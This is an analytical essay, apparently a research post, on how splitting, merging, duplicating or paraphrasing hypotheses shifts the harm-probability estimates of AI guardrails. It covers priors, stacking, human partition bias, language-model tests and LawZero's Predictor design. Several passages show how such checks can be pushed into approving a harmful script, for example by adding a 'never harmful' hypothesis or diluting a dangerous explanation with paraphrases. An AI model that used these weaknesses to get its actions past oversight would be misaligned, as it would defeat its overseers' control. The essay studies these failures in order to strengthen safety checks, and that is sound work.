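Suppose someone adds a definition, such as that "corrupt" means "disk fault or software fault or operator error". Logically, this adds no information about whether the backups are corrupt. Halpern and Koller call a method "robust" if such additions never change its conclusions. They prove that a robust method yields essentially no conclusions about a probability beyond what follows logically from the statements. At most, it can narrow "between 0.2 and 0.9" to "strictly between 0.2 and 0.9".

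They also define a weaker property, representation independence, which requires a method to give equivalent answers whenever someone translates the statements into another vocabulary that preserves their logical relations. From facts that are certain, such a method can conclude that a claim has probability 0 or 1, but otherwise only that its probability is somewhere in between.

The reason is easiest to see for a method that gives a single number. Suppose that with no information it gives "the backups are corrupt" a probability of α, strictly between 0 and 1. Now divide the possibilities into "disk fault", "software fault" and "no fault", exactly one of which is true. "Corrupt" can be translated as either "disk fault" or "software fault", so each must have a probability of α. "Disk fault or software fault" is also a legitimate translation, so it must have a probability of α too. But its probability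 is the sum of the other two, 2α, which equals α only if α is zero.

When the statements are themselves about probabilities, representation-independent methods can go slightly beyond logic. In a 1995 version of their paper, Halpern and Koller claimed that a representation-independent method that also ignored irrelevant information in a minimal sense was essentially limited to logic in every case. Jaeger showed that this was wrong, and Halpern and Koller now rely on full robustness for the general result. They give an example of a representation-independent method that goes beyond logic, though nobody would want to use it. Given only that a probability is at least 1/4, the method gives a lower bound of 1/3, and in all other cases it adds nothing to what follows logically.

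Halpern and Koller also prove that no representation-independent method can assume by default that unrelated things are independent. A guardrail that used such a method would need an explicit assumption that a coin in another city has nothing to do with the backups. They say their proof techniques worked for every definition of representation independence they tried, so the problem probably doesn't come from a poor choice of definition.

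They compromise by choosing which changes of description should make no difference and looking for a set of priors that those changes leave the same. They update every prior in the set on the information and accept only the conclusions that hold under all the updated priors. The method is unaffected by a change of description exactly when the sets of priors for the two descriptions correspond. Protecting against every logically possible change requires including every prior that rules nothing out, and those priors agree on little more than what logic alone establishes. A guardrail that took the highest harm probability over all those priors would block any action that it couldn't prove safe.

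A smaller set of priors supports more conclusions. Halpern and Koller describe one that contains every prior under which separate parts of the vocabulary are independent. If the backups and the coin are separate parts, someone can divide "corrupt" into kinds of fault without changing the conclusions, and the method still treats the coin as irrelevant. The designer has to decide what the separate parts are, and a translation that mixed them could change the conclusions. For every probability from 0 to 1, the set includes a prior that gives corruption that probability. The set therefore preserves independence but doesn't narrow down how likely corruption is, and a designer who wants a number has to restrict the set further.

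Bayesian updating from a single given prior avoids these impossibility results. Halpern and Koller note that two differently worded descriptions of the same event then have the same effect. If the designer also carries the prior over correctly to a new description, the average stays the same, though the result of a threshold rule can still change. Designers without a prior often look for one that stays the same under certain transformations, such as rotating an image. Halpern and Koller regard this as a special case of their own approach, with one prior instead of a set.

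## Which choices of prior, grouping or weighting reduce the dependence?

A designer with no records for setting a prior can still keep duplicate hypotheses from distorting the average. The four main methods are merging hypotheses that are really the same, making similar hypotheses share their weight, weighting each hypothesis by the length of its description, and fitting the weights to past outcomes. All four work well on exact copies, but none determines how much weight to give hypotheses that make the same predictions about every observation and different predictions about harm. Fitting the weights to past outcomes can also badly underestimate the probability of a harm that has never happened.

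### Merging hypotheses before weighting them

If two entries assign the same probability to every possible observation, and to harm from every possible action, a designer can replace them with one entry before assigning any priors. In the earlier example, ninety-nine entries for the benign hypothesis become one, and the average goes back from 0.0030 to 0.1005. Similarly, merging the ten identical pieces of the dangerous hypothesis gives one entry with their combined weight, so the α rule includes the hypothesis again.

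Giving equal weight to each causal graph can produce very different priors from giving equal weight to each group of equivalent graphs. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Three variables can form 25 graphs without loops. Graphs that fit any set of passive observations equally well belong to the same Markov equivalence class, and the 25 graphs fall into 11 classes. One class contains the six graphs in which every pair of variables has a direct link, one graph for each causal order. This class has a prior of 6/25 (24%) if each graph gets equal weight, but 1/11 (9%) if each class does.

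*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) reports a computer count of the classes for up to ten variables. The ratio of classes to graphs seems to level off at about 0.267, so the average class contains just under four graphs. The most common class size is one graph, and weighting all graphs equally gives these single-graph classes less weight than larger ones.

Classes can be far larger when each variable has few direct links. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) studies random graphs in which p controls how common links are. Over a wide range of sparse graphs, the number of graphs equivalent to a randomly drawn one grows almost exponentially with 1/p, or faster. For graphs that allow hidden common causes or feedback loops, the expected class size grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. Weighting graphs equally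 can then give a very different prior from weighting classes equally.

But graphs in the same class can imply different effects for the same action. Suppose heavy disk load and failed backups tend to occur together in a server's logs. The load may cause the failures, or the failures may cause the load because the server keeps retrying its backups. Both hypotheses fit the logs equally well. An agent proposes a script that would put a heavy load on the disks. The probability of harm is 0.30 if load causes failures and 0.02 if failures cause load. If a designer merges the two hypotheses and averages their harm probabilities, the maximum falls from 0.30 to 0.16, and the script passes a guardrail with a limit of 0.20. If the designer keeps only one hypothesis to represent the class, the estimate is 0.30 or 0.02, depending on which is kept.

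In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio warns that common training methods, which look for one explanation that fits the data, are likely to settle unintentionally on one causal model and ignore others that fit equally well. Their predictions can then be confidently wrong, possibly about something very important.

It is safer to use the classes only to set weights, and to keep members that disagree about harm as separate entries. The designer must then decide how to divide each class's weight among its members. Suppose a script changes variable A, and harm can follow only if this affects variable C. With equal weights on the 25 graphs, the probability that A affects C is 9/25, or 36%. With equal weights on the 11 classes, shared evenly within each class, it is 30%. If the logs then rule out every class except the one in which every pair of variables is directly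 linked, the probability is 50% under both priors, because A comes before C in three of the six causal orders.

More logs of the same kind would leave the estimate at 50%. Counting classes changes only the weights between classes, which further observations would usually have corrected anyway. Passive observation can't correct the weights within a class, but an experiment could. For example, engineers could put a heavy load on a test server and see whether its backups fail.

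Gustafsson and the philosopher Olle Torpman faced a similar problem in defending the view that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should follow the most probable one. Suppose someone gives theory A a probability of 40%, theory B 35% and theory C 25%. If A is split into two versions with 20% each, B becomes the most probable theory, even if the two versions always recommend the same actions. Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting theories as one if the person is certain that they will never face a choice where those theories recommend different actions.

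A guardrail could merge hypotheses that give the same harm probability for every action it will ever check. Splitting a hypothesis by the result of an unrelated coin toss would then never create a new one. But two hypotheses that disagree only about one rare action would stay separate, so this rule doesn't help with near-duplicates. Exact duplicates can also be hard to identify. When the hypotheses are programs, no general procedure can decide whether two of them always produce the same output.

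### Sharing weight among similar hypotheses

A dilution prior assigns a weight to a whole cluster of similar models and shares it among the members, so the designer doesn't have to merge them. In *Dilution priors*, George (2010) suggests three ways to construct one: dividing the space of models into neighbourhoods, adjusting for correlation between the predictors, and measuring the distance between each pair of models.

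*The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* shows how to do this for its duplicated predictor, which appears k times. Suppose every other predictor has a prior probability θ of being in the model. If each copy instead has a prior probability of

1 − (1 − θ)^(1/k),

and the copies are independent, the probability that the model contains at least one of them is θ. With θ = 1/2, each of four copies gets 0.16 and each of ten copies gets 0.07.

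A common compromise is to give each possible number of predictors equal weight, then divide that weight among the models with that number. The table shows the results of all three priors for the earlier example, in which the evidence against the duplicated predictor is ten to one. The calculations assume that there are no other predictors.

| Copies of the predictor | Equal weight on each model | Equal weight on each number of predictors | Dilution prior |
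|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 60% | 29% | 9% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 9% |

Each entry is the posterior probability that the predictor belongs in the model. Only the dilution prior removes the inflation. The compromise slows it, because the prior odds grow in proportion to k instead of 2^k − 1.

What the researcher believes determines whether the dependence should be removed. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* gives the example of several highly correlated genes. If a biologist thinks each gene has its own 50% chance of belonging in the model, equal weights on the models are correct, and dilution would introduce an error. If the biologist thinks the group as a whole has a 50% chance, dilution is correct.

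Dilution can also interfere with rules that test entries one at a time. The median probability model keeps a predictor only if its posterior probability of inclusion is at least 1/2. With four copies of a predictor, θ = 1/2 and the dilution prior, no copy's inclusion probability can exceed 32%, so the rule leaves out all four even if the data show conclusively that the predictor matters. The α rule has the same weakness, so a designer who combines it with a dilution prior may protect the average from duplicates but still lose a dangerous hypothesis from the plausible set.

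Economists have used dilution priors to study why some countries grow faster than others. The main theories emphasize geography, trade and institutions, each of which can be measured in several ways. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019) describes a prior by Durlauf and colleagues that gives equal probability to each theory instead of each model. A theory then doesn't gain weight just because it can be modeled in many ways. Researchers still have to decide which models belong to the same theory.

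Steel also reports that Moser and Hofmarcher used data on growth in Africa to compare equal weights, a dilution prior based on neighbourhoods, and a prior that allows two factors to interact only if the model also includes each factor separately. The three priors predicted about equally well but gave very different probabilities that particular factors belonged in the model. Testing predictions may therefore not be enough to choose a guardrail's prior. Priors that predict past records equally well can imply different causes, and the harm from a new action may depend on which causes are correct.

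Near-duplicates are harder than exact copies. For patterns of correlation other than exact copies, *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* describes general recommendations as "far less clear". One approach, which climate scientists have used for models that share components, is to divide each model's weight by

1 + Σ exp(−(d/s)²).

The sum runs over the other models, d is the distance to each one, and s is a scale that the scientists choose. The distance between two identical models is zero, so each gets half the normal weight and together they count as one model, while two very different models count as two.

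Anything in between depends on s. The earlier list has one harmful hypothesis (harm probability 0.2) and one benign hypothesis (0.001), which fit the evidence equally well. Suppose we add a near-copy of the benign one with the same harm probability.

| Distance between the benign pair | Number of hypotheses they count as | Average harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| s | 1.46 | 0.082 |
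| 2s | 1.96 | 0.068 |

If the pair is 2s apart, doubling s moves the estimate from the last row to the middle one. A guardrail with a limit of 0.075 would then block an action it would otherwise have permitted, even though the hypotheses and the evidence would be the same.

The designer also has to decide which predictions to compare. A distance based on past logs would be zero between "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded", so the two hypotheses would share the weight of one. Yet they give harm probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 for the script that switches off the log. If the list also has an unrelated hypothesis that fits equally well and gives 0.01, sharing the weight lowers the average probability of harm from 0.31 to 0.23. Including predictions about harm in the distance would avoid mistaking the two hypotheses for duplicates. Climate scientists face the same choice, because two models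 can match on past temperatures and differ in their forecasts.

### Weighting by length of description

Merging and dilution both require someone to notice that hypotheses are related, but a prior based on description length can divide the weight automatically. For hypotheses written as computer programs, Bengio suggests the kind of prior that Cohen and colleagues mentioned, which is proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the hypothesis's description in some language.

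Suppose someone replaces a hypothesis with 2^k versions that differ only in the results of k irrelevant coin tosses. Each version needs k extra bits to record the results, so together they weigh

2^k × 2^−(L + k) = 2^−L,

the same as the original. With ten tosses there are 1,024 versions, each with 1/1,024 of the original weight. The average doesn't change, even if nobody realizes that the tosses are irrelevant.

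The cancellation is exact only if the versions replace the original. If the original stays on the list, the total weight doubles. If the list contains the original and all the versions with one to ten tosses, the total is eleven times the original weight. A designer can limit this growth by using a language in which no complete description is the beginning of another, because the weights of all the descriptions then add up to at most 1.

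The choice of language is a bigger problem. Suppose a language has a short built-in term for a log entry but needs 20 more bits to define the actual loss of a record. "Harm was recorded" then gets a prior 2^20 (about a million) times that of "harm occurred". For the script that switches off the log, the average probability of harm is barely above 0.01. In a language with the opposite bias, it is just below 0.90. The α rule would keep "harm occurred" in the plausible set under the first language only if α were below about one in a million.

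A difference of 20 bits matters much less when the hypotheses predict different observations. In the server example, 13 or 14 restore tests offset it on average.

Any general-purpose programming language can simulate any other, so description lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, however long the descriptions are. Computer scientists sometimes play down the choice of language for this reason, and the difference does stop mattering in the limit of unlimited evidence. With limited evidence, the choice can still matter, because a translator can easily take thousands of bits and a difference of 20 bits is enough to reverse the decision about the log.

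Bengio sees one such bias as an advantage. If the language can refer to human knowledge, a known theory can be specified by citing a paper or an encyclopedia entry. Picking one article out of a million takes about 20 bits. A completely new theory takes more, because it has to be picked from a much larger set of possibilities. Theories that people have proposed therefore start with more weight, and so do new theories that build on familiar concepts. Bengio argues that it might then be possible to check approximately that the system hasn't missed any plausible theory that people have written down, including theories that predict harm.

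This is a sensible way to express knowledge in a prior, since people have already thought about many of the ways things go wrong. It helps less with dangers nobody has described, and it makes the prior sensitive to what people happen to write about. For example, an encyclopedia article on a harmless explanation would shorten that explanation's description even if the article contained no new evidence.

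### Fitting the weights to past outcomes

Stacking gives up the idea that a weight is the probability that a hypothesis is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, leave out each observation in turn and ask how well each model predicts it from the rest. They then choose the weights that maximize

Σᵢ log(Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ)),

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability or density that model k assigns to the left-out observation yᵢ. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Identical models make identical predictions, so only their total weight affects the score, and adding a copy can't change the best combined prediction.

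Yao and colleagues checked this in a simulation with data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none matched the true distribution. If 15 observations average exactly 3.4, Bayesian averaging with equal priors gives the model with a mean of 4 about 18% of the weight. Listing that model ten times raises its total weight to 69%.

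The researchers added more and more copies of this model and averaged the results over 500 repetitions, each time scoring the predictions on 200 new observations. Bayesian averaging shifted towards the copied model and its predictions got worse. Stacking's predictions stayed the same, apart from small numerical fluctuations. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, says that only stacking has this immunity to duplicates, and that Bayesian averaging and several other methods often perform disastrously when the list contains many similar weak models.

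Stacking also reduces a less visible dependence on description, which comes from the priors that many models place on their own unknown quantities. Yao gives an example in which the data lie close to zero and a model's unknown mean has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the fitted model's predictions, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, because the wider prior spreads its weight over values far from the data. Stacking is much less sensitive to the prior's width because it compares how well each model predicts an observation after being fitted to the others.

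This can matter even when the true model is on the list. In another simulation, Yao and colleagues used 15 regression models, the largest of which was the true model. With a large sample, nearly all the methods they compared gave that model almost all the weight, but Bayesian averaging did not, because of the priors on the models' coefficients.

*Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth, 2024) applies stacking to programs that make random choices. Such a program can follow different paths, and the paper shows that its ordinary posterior is a Bayesian average over them. Stacking weights gave better and more robust predictions than the Bayesian weights on both synthetic and real data. Equal weights also beat the Bayesian weights in some cases, but did very badly in others. The stacking result is encouraging for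 guardrails whose hypotheses are programs, as in LawZero's design.

Reichelt and colleagues interpret a Bayesian weight as the probability that one path generated all the data, and a stacking weight as an estimate of the probability that a new observation will come from that path. If the true model is on the list and the prior is correct, the Bayesian average describes what to expect of future data, and Yao shows that the posterior probabilities are then the weights with the best expected score on those data. Stacking chooses different weights because it estimates the expected score from past outcomes.

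Suppose a script has destroyed records in 5 of 100 runs. If each hypothesis gives a fixed rate of harm, stacking gets the best score by choosing weights that make the average rate equal to the observed 5%. With hypotheses at 20% and 0.1%, about a quarter of the weight goes to the more harmful one. Copying either hypothesis, or adding one with a rate of 1% or 50%, doesn't change the estimate, because the best combination still matches the observed frequency.

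If harm has never been observed, stacking puts all the weight on the hypothesis with the lowest rate of harm, because that gives the best score. After a single safe run, stacking would put the probability of harm at 0.001, whereas Bayesian averaging with equal priors would put it at 0.089. Someone who wanted the script approved could add a hypothesis that it never causes harm. This would lower the stacking estimate to zero and the Bayesian estimate, with equal priors on the three hypotheses, to 0.058. For rare and serious harms, stacking is therefore easier to manipulate than the Bayesian averaging it was meant to improve, even though adding copies of an existing hypothesis doesn't change the stacking estimate.

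Yao and colleagues acknowledge that stacking can be unstable in very small samples. They found that their approximation for left-out observations was poor when a model had fewer than about five observations per unknown quantity. Yao also describes a version in which the weights vary with the situation, so a guardrail could weight the same hypotheses differently for database scripts and network changes. Sharing information between situations makes these weights more stable. For an untried kind of action, though, all the information would have to come from other kinds.

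A guardrail could avoid the shortage of recorded harms by fitting the weights to ordinary log entries. This works only if hypotheses that differ about harm also predict different entries. "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same entries while the log works, so every division of weight between them gets the same score. Such a tie is harmless when two models are exact copies, because the prediction is the same however the weight is divided. But these two hypotheses give different probabilities of harm for the script that switches off the log, so the estimate for that script could be anything from 0.01 to 0.90, depending on the division.

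## How does the problem appear when people or neural networks list and judge the hypotheses?

People who judge probabilities directly usually fail to carry their weights over correctly to a new list of hypotheses, although the arithmetic is simple. When a list leaves causes out, they give most of the weight of the missing causes to the ones that remain. When a list divides a cause in two, they tend to give the two parts more total weight than they gave the whole. Some language models make similar mistakes, although few researchers have tested them. The estimates of a guardrail that gets its probabilities from engineers or a neural network can therefore change with how the hypotheses are listed, even if its own calculations are correct.

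### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that lists the ways a system can fail, grouped into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) tested whether people notice what such a tree leaves out. Its tree listed reasons a car might fail to start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, and a seventh covered "All Other Problems".

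Participants estimated how many of every 100 delays from starting failures each category caused. Some saw the full tree of causes, and others saw it with three branches removed. The instructions warned both groups that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Removing branches doesn't change why cars fail to start, so the "other" category should have absorbed the missing branches' shares, but *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that it didn't absorb all of them.

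| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share needed to match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students answered almost as if the missing branches did not exist. The four categories they saw had a combined share of 61.1% on the full tree. Rescaling those shares to add up to 100% gives 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel, 12.4% for the engine and 12.8% for "other". The students' averages were 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%.

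Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same reduced tree. This difference is uncertain because the groups of mechanics were small. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

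Suppose engineers judged the causes of a server fault in the same way as the students. Suppose also that a script had a 50% chance of destroying records if the cause was "other" or a branch missing from the reduced tree, and no chance otherwise. The probability of harm would be 0.234 with the full tree and 0.07 with the reduced tree, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.20 would block the script only if the engineers used the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a reduced tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore lower the estimated probability of a failure as well as change how likely each cause seems.

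Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch into two. Participants then judged the problems on it to be more important than when the branch was whole. Adding detail without splitting a branch had only small effects. Splitting the branch therefore raised its total weight, as adding a copy of it would.

### The pull towards equal shares

A later explanation is that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found this bias in judgments of both separate events and continuous quantities. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

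The wording of a question can suggest a list of hypotheses even when nobody writes one down. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* describes an example from earlier work by Fox and Rottenstreich, in which two questions about the same event suggest different probabilities. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, "hotter" or "not hotter", and so a probability of 1/2. Asking which day will be the hottest suggests seven possibilities, and so a probability of 1/7 for Sunday.

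A simple model of the bias mixes a person's belief with equal shares. If there are k entries and the belief in one of them is b, the judged probability is

(1 − λ)b + λ/k,

where λ measures the pull towards equality. For illustration, take an engineer with λ = 0.4 who believes that the backups have a 25% chance of being corrupt. With two entries, "corrupt" and "working", the engineer judges corruption to be 35% likely. With the harm probabilities of 0.50 and 0.02 from the server example, the average is 0.188. If the list divides "corrupt" into disk faults, software faults and operator errors, their judged total is 45% and the average rises to 0.236. A guardrail with a limit of 0.20 would permit the script with the first list and block it with the second.

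Unlike full-weight copies, these pieces can't raise this engineer's total above 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.55, however many kinds of corruption the list contains.

The pull towards equal shares doesn't fully explain the fault-tree results. If the students who saw a reduced tree believed that the missing and other causes accounted for 47% of failures, a pull towards 25%, the equal share with four categories, could not have lowered their answer to 14%. They probably also failed to think of the missing causes. But that isn't a complete explanation either, because Fox and Clemen found partition dependence that the greater visibility of listed events could not fully explain.

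*Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general account in which people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some "support", roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is support. Splitting a description into its parts can bring more evidence to mind, so the parts can have more support in total than the whole. For example, if "the backups work" has a support of 3 and "the backups are corrupt" has 1, the judged probability of corruption is 25%. If three kinds of corruption have a support of 0.5 each, their total is 1.5 and the probability rises to 33%. Splitting "the backups work" would lower it instead.

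The theory also predicts that people's probabilities for two alternatives will add up to 1, while separate judgments of three or more will usually add up to more than 1. Checking only that "harm" and "no harm" add up to 1 could miss the problem. The bias is weaker when people estimate frequencies, but it was still large for the fault-tree question, where people did estimate frequencies.

Asking for a range instead of a single probability doesn't remove the bias. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports experiments in which people's lower and upper limits also depended on how the question divided the possibilities. So if a guardrail used the highest probability that an engineer considered plausible, that number could also depend on how the hypotheses were listed.

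### Tests of language models

Language models learn from human writing, and nothing forces the probabilities they give in answer to separate questions to sum correctly. There is still little direct evidence about how splitting or merging hypotheses affects their estimates.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests Jev, a model built to return decisions with probabilities, and Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model. In one test, exactly one of three labels applies, so the probability of "A or B" should equal the sum of the probabilities of A and B. On average, both models gave "A or B" a lower probability than that sum, by 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen. Their overall violation scores were much closer, at 0.138 for Jev and 0.158 for Qwen. This suggests that nearly all of Jev's errors went in the same direction, while Qwen's went in both directions and partly cancelled out in the average.

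Jev's error was lower with two alternatives (0.064 for a statement and its negation) than with three labels (0.141). *Beyond Calibration* points out that support theory describes the same pattern in people.

A gap of 0.137 could change a guardrail's decision. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to "a disk fault or a software fault has corrupted the backups", but its separate answers for the two faults add up to 0.387. With the harm probabilities from the server example, the average probability of harm is 0.14 using the combined question and 0.206 using the separate ones. A guardrail with a limit of 0.20 would therefore block the action only if the model was asked about the faults separately.

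*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) studies the same problem in models that answer questions about images. In one repair, called parse-and-sum, a program reads the names in the merged option "A or B" and adds the model's probabilities for A and B from the original question, where they are separate options. This sum replaces the model's own answer for "A or B". If the program averages the original answers over three orderings of the options, the probabilities add up exactly. This repair also improved the models' accuracy and calibration (how well their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies). The paper's own method, CORE, was more accurate than parse-and-sum by 3.6 percentage points on one model and 1.7 on another.

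Parse-and-sum works only when a merged option names its parts, so it can't handle an option such as "left half". A guardrail would often have the same difficulty, because "the backups are corrupt" doesn't list the kinds of corruption it includes. Parse-and-sum also leaves the model's own answer unchanged when a question adds a new option.

Showing a model all the alternatives at once may also help. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), researchers asked a Gemma model about 480 events involving dice and their complements. When a single prompt contained both an event and its complement, and the model could reason before answering, the two probabilities almost always added to 1. The answers were also significantly more accurate than when the researchers asked about each event separately. But because the prompt both showed the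 two events together and allowed reasoning, the result doesn't show which helped more. The experiment also tested only two-way divisions, which people and Jev handle better than three-way ones.

None of these three studies tests estimates of harm from an AI agent's actions. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma are also much smaller than the leading models, which may be more consistent. The studies show that some neural networks have this fault, but they don't show how often a guardrail would make a wrong decision because of it.

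### The Predictor and the Explainer

In its 2026 design, LawZero tries to avoid this kind of inconsistency by training a network, the Predictor, to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Its variables are true-or-false statements in natural language, mathematics or code. Given a context, the Predictor returns the probability of a statement such as "running this script will destroy customer records".

The Predictor can estimate the probability of harm directly or with an Explainer, a trained model that generates statements relevant to the question. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth. It might generate "the backups are corrupt" and "the disk is full", perhaps with a diagram of how they depend on each other. The Predictor then samples a truth value for each statement and estimates the probability of harm given those values.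 The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results.

The guardrail limits how much an output can raise the log-odds of harm compared with staying silent. If the chance of harm is 1% with silence and 3% with the output, the log-odds rise by 1.12. A change from 0.01% to 0.03% gives nearly the same increase, 1.10, while a change from 30% to 50% gives only 0.85. With a limit of 1, the guardrail would withhold the first two outputs and release the third.

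Suppose the Explainer often suggests the same idea in different words. The definition of the Explainer includes no step that removes paraphrases or reduces their weight, so whether the system counts them repeatedly has to be inferred from how the averaging works. If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, it should not. For any statement z,

P(harm) = P(z) × P(harm | z) + P(not z) × P(harm | not z).

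If z is "the backups are corrupt", this gives the earlier average of 0.14. A paraphrase or any unrelated statement gives the same result, because every statement is either true or false. The Explainer could therefore suggest one idea ten times as often as another without changing the expected average. Its suggestions determine which statements the system uses, but the Predictor supplies their weights.

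This protection fails if the Predictor doesn't recognize a paraphrase. Suppose one set contains both "the backups are corrupt" and "the backup files are damaged", and the Predictor treats them as independent, each with a probability of 0.25. The probability that at least one is true is then 0.4375. If the harm probability is 0.50 when either is true, the average rises from 0.14 to 0.23. A Predictor that recognized the paraphrase would treat the two sentences as either both true or both false, and the average would stay at 0.14.

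Repetition can also affect the average estimate when the Predictor gives inconsistent answers for different sets of explanations. Suppose it estimates a harm probability of 0.10 after considering one explanation and 0.40 after considering another. If the Explainer suggests them equally often, the average is 0.25. If it suggests five paraphrases of the first for every mention of the second, the average is 0.15, as if someone had added copies of the first. A designer could check for this by comparing the estimates from different sets before averaging them. Large differences that don't shrink with more sampling would mean that the Predictor is inconsistent.

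Comparing the output with silence doesn't remove such an error. Suppose an output has a 50% chance of causing harm under one explanation and 1% under another, while silence has a 1% chance under both. If the first explanation has a weight of 0.25, releasing the output raises the log-odds of harm by 2.72 compared with silence. If paraphrases of the second explanation multiply its odds by nine, the increase is only 1.03. A guardrail with a limit of 2 would withhold the output without the paraphrases and release it with them.

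Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect the Predictor to learn which statements are equivalent. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer has to include the truth of that claim among its statements. Differently worded claims can therefore produce several statements about one fact, but the Predictor should be able to explain the data more compactly by representing that fact once. The training objective also penalizes inconsistent probabilities. These arguments are reasonable but depend on how well training works. The tests of Jev and Qwen are only indirect evidence of whether the Predictor will learn these equivalences, because LawZero doesn't plan to start it from an existing language model.

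The paper's accuracy argument also leaves the question open. It assumes that, with enough training, the Predictor's answers become close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face. The paper then proves that confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare. If the assumption holds, the Predictor will usually reproduce the posterior's weights, including any extra weight that the prior gives to an idea with many descriptions, unless the data correct it.

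"Nearly all" allows errors on rare questions, which may include those about unusual and dangerous actions. The design partly addresses this by requiring a minimum weight for questions about harm during training. A small error in probability can also be a large error in log-odds. Suppose the posterior gives harm a probability of 0.001 if the system stays silent and 0.004 if it releases an output, an increase of 1.39 in log-odds. If the Predictor's second estimate were too low by only 0.003, its estimates would show no increase.

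If a guardrail instead took the maximum harm probability over the explanations it sampled, repetition would matter even with a perfectly consistent Predictor, because the maximum can include only explanations the Explainer has suggested. Suppose the only dangerous explanation makes up 5% of the Explainer's suggestions. Twenty independent samples would miss it 36% of the time. If extra paraphrases of harmless explanations reduced its share to 1%, twenty samples would miss it 82% of the time.

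### Hypotheses that a network can build in several ways

A network that samples hypotheses can also give too much weight to those it can build in more ways. This has happened in generative flow networks, which build an object step by step. Training aims to make the probability of producing each object proportional to a score. If the score is a hypothesis's prior times its likelihood, the network samples from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues cite 2022 work that used such networks to learn causal graphs, although their own design doesn't depend on this method.

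Different sequences of steps often produce the same object, and these networks can allow for that if the program recognizes identical results. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) describes a case where the program doesn't. A graph has three interchangeable nodes, and the next step attaches a new node to one of them. All three choices produce the same graph, but removing the new node is the only way back. Standard training counted the three choices as distinct, which made the flow along that step three times too large. The paper's solution was to find the equivalent actions and add their probabilities during training, which requires checking the possible actions at each step.

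*Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) found a simpler correction using automorphisms, which are ways of swapping a graph's nodes that leave its connections unchanged. A triangle has six automorphisms, and a path of three nodes has two. For a step between two graphs,

equivalent ways forward / equivalent ways back = automorphisms before / automorphisms after.

Ordinary training ignores this ratio at every step. Multiplying the ratios along a sequence cancels the terms for the intermediate graphs. If the sequence starts from a single node, only 1 divided by the final graph's number of automorphisms remains. The network therefore produces symmetric graphs too rarely. For example, if a triangle and a three-node path have equal scores, the path appears three times as often. The designer can correct this by multiplying each finished graph's score by its number of automorphisms, which avoids counting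 equivalent actions at every step. In the paper's experiments, the corrected network sampled graphs in close to the intended proportions and produced more varied graphs with high scores.

The uncorrected error is another case of added copies. Three numbered nodes can form a path in three ways, depending on which node is in the middle, but a triangle in only one. The network in effect gives each numbered version full weight.

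Suppose a guardrail blocks any script whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.20, and two hypotheses about three interchangeable servers are equally probable. Under the first, a fault can spread between any two servers, and a script has a harm probability of 0.50. Under the second, the servers form a chain, and the harm probability is 0.02. The correct average is 0.26, so the guardrail should block the script. An uncorrected network would sample the first hypothesis 25% of the time and the second 75% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.14, and the guardrail would wrongly permit the script.

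The correction would cause an error if the nodes weren't interchangeable. In a causal graph whose nodes are "disk load", "backup failure" and "network delay", changing which one is in the middle creates a different hypothesis. The three versions of the chain should keep separate weights, with priors that reflect how plausible each one is.

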